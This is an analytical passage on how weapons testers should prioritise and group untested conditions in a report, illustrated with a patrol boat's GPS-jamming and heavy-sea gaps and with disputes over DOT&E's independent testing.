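A drafter who fears leaving something out may list every gap, and readers can still miss the important ones. Suppose the patrol boat's report lists 40 caveats in no particular order, and GPS jamming appears among items such as paint colour, seabirds and the age of the pier. An official who has time to read only five, picked at random, has a one in eight chance of reading about jamming. If the testers listed the gaps with the worst plausible consequences first, jamming would be near the top.

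Long lists can also exaggerate risk. If people tend to give each row an equal share, a rival contractor could make heavy seas look worse by splitting them into "rough", "very rough" and "high", even though the three together make up 6 percent of patrol hours in the wave records. Keeping related conditions in one row and printing their total share makes this harder. But the drafter should not merge rows that need different remedies, because a row labelled "weather and interference" would hide the jamming again.

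Someone who opposes the boat altogether can always name another untested condition, so the list should include only those that help an official compare the boat with the crewed launches it would replace. Jamming belongs on the list because a trial could change the fielding decision. The list can leave out volcanic ash if the harbour has no volcano nearby, since nobody has tested the crewed launches in ash either.

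Complaints that testers hold up weapons predate Hegseth's reforms. Lebanon24 describes past attempts in Congress to abolish DOT&E or to bar it from delaying programme schedules. Delay can do real harm, and Schmidt and colleagues strongly support independent testing but also argue that the armed forces need to update their software quickly to keep up with adversaries. Hegseth has gone further, declaring that "Speed to delivery is now our organizing principle", as Military Times reports.

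A shorter list of gaps would not necessarily satisfy officials who dislike scrutiny. According to Defense News' sources, officials took their concerns to the White House when DOT&E planned to add Golden Dome to its oversight list, before it had published any findings about the system. A drafter who removes a serious caveat to avoid a dispute may therefore leave the decision authority less informed without preventing the dispute.

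For the patrol boat, three gaps belong on the first page: GPS jamming, heavy seas and later software builds. The rest can go in an annex that explains how the testers chose the order. An official who disagrees with the order, or an investigator after an accident, can still find a gap there.
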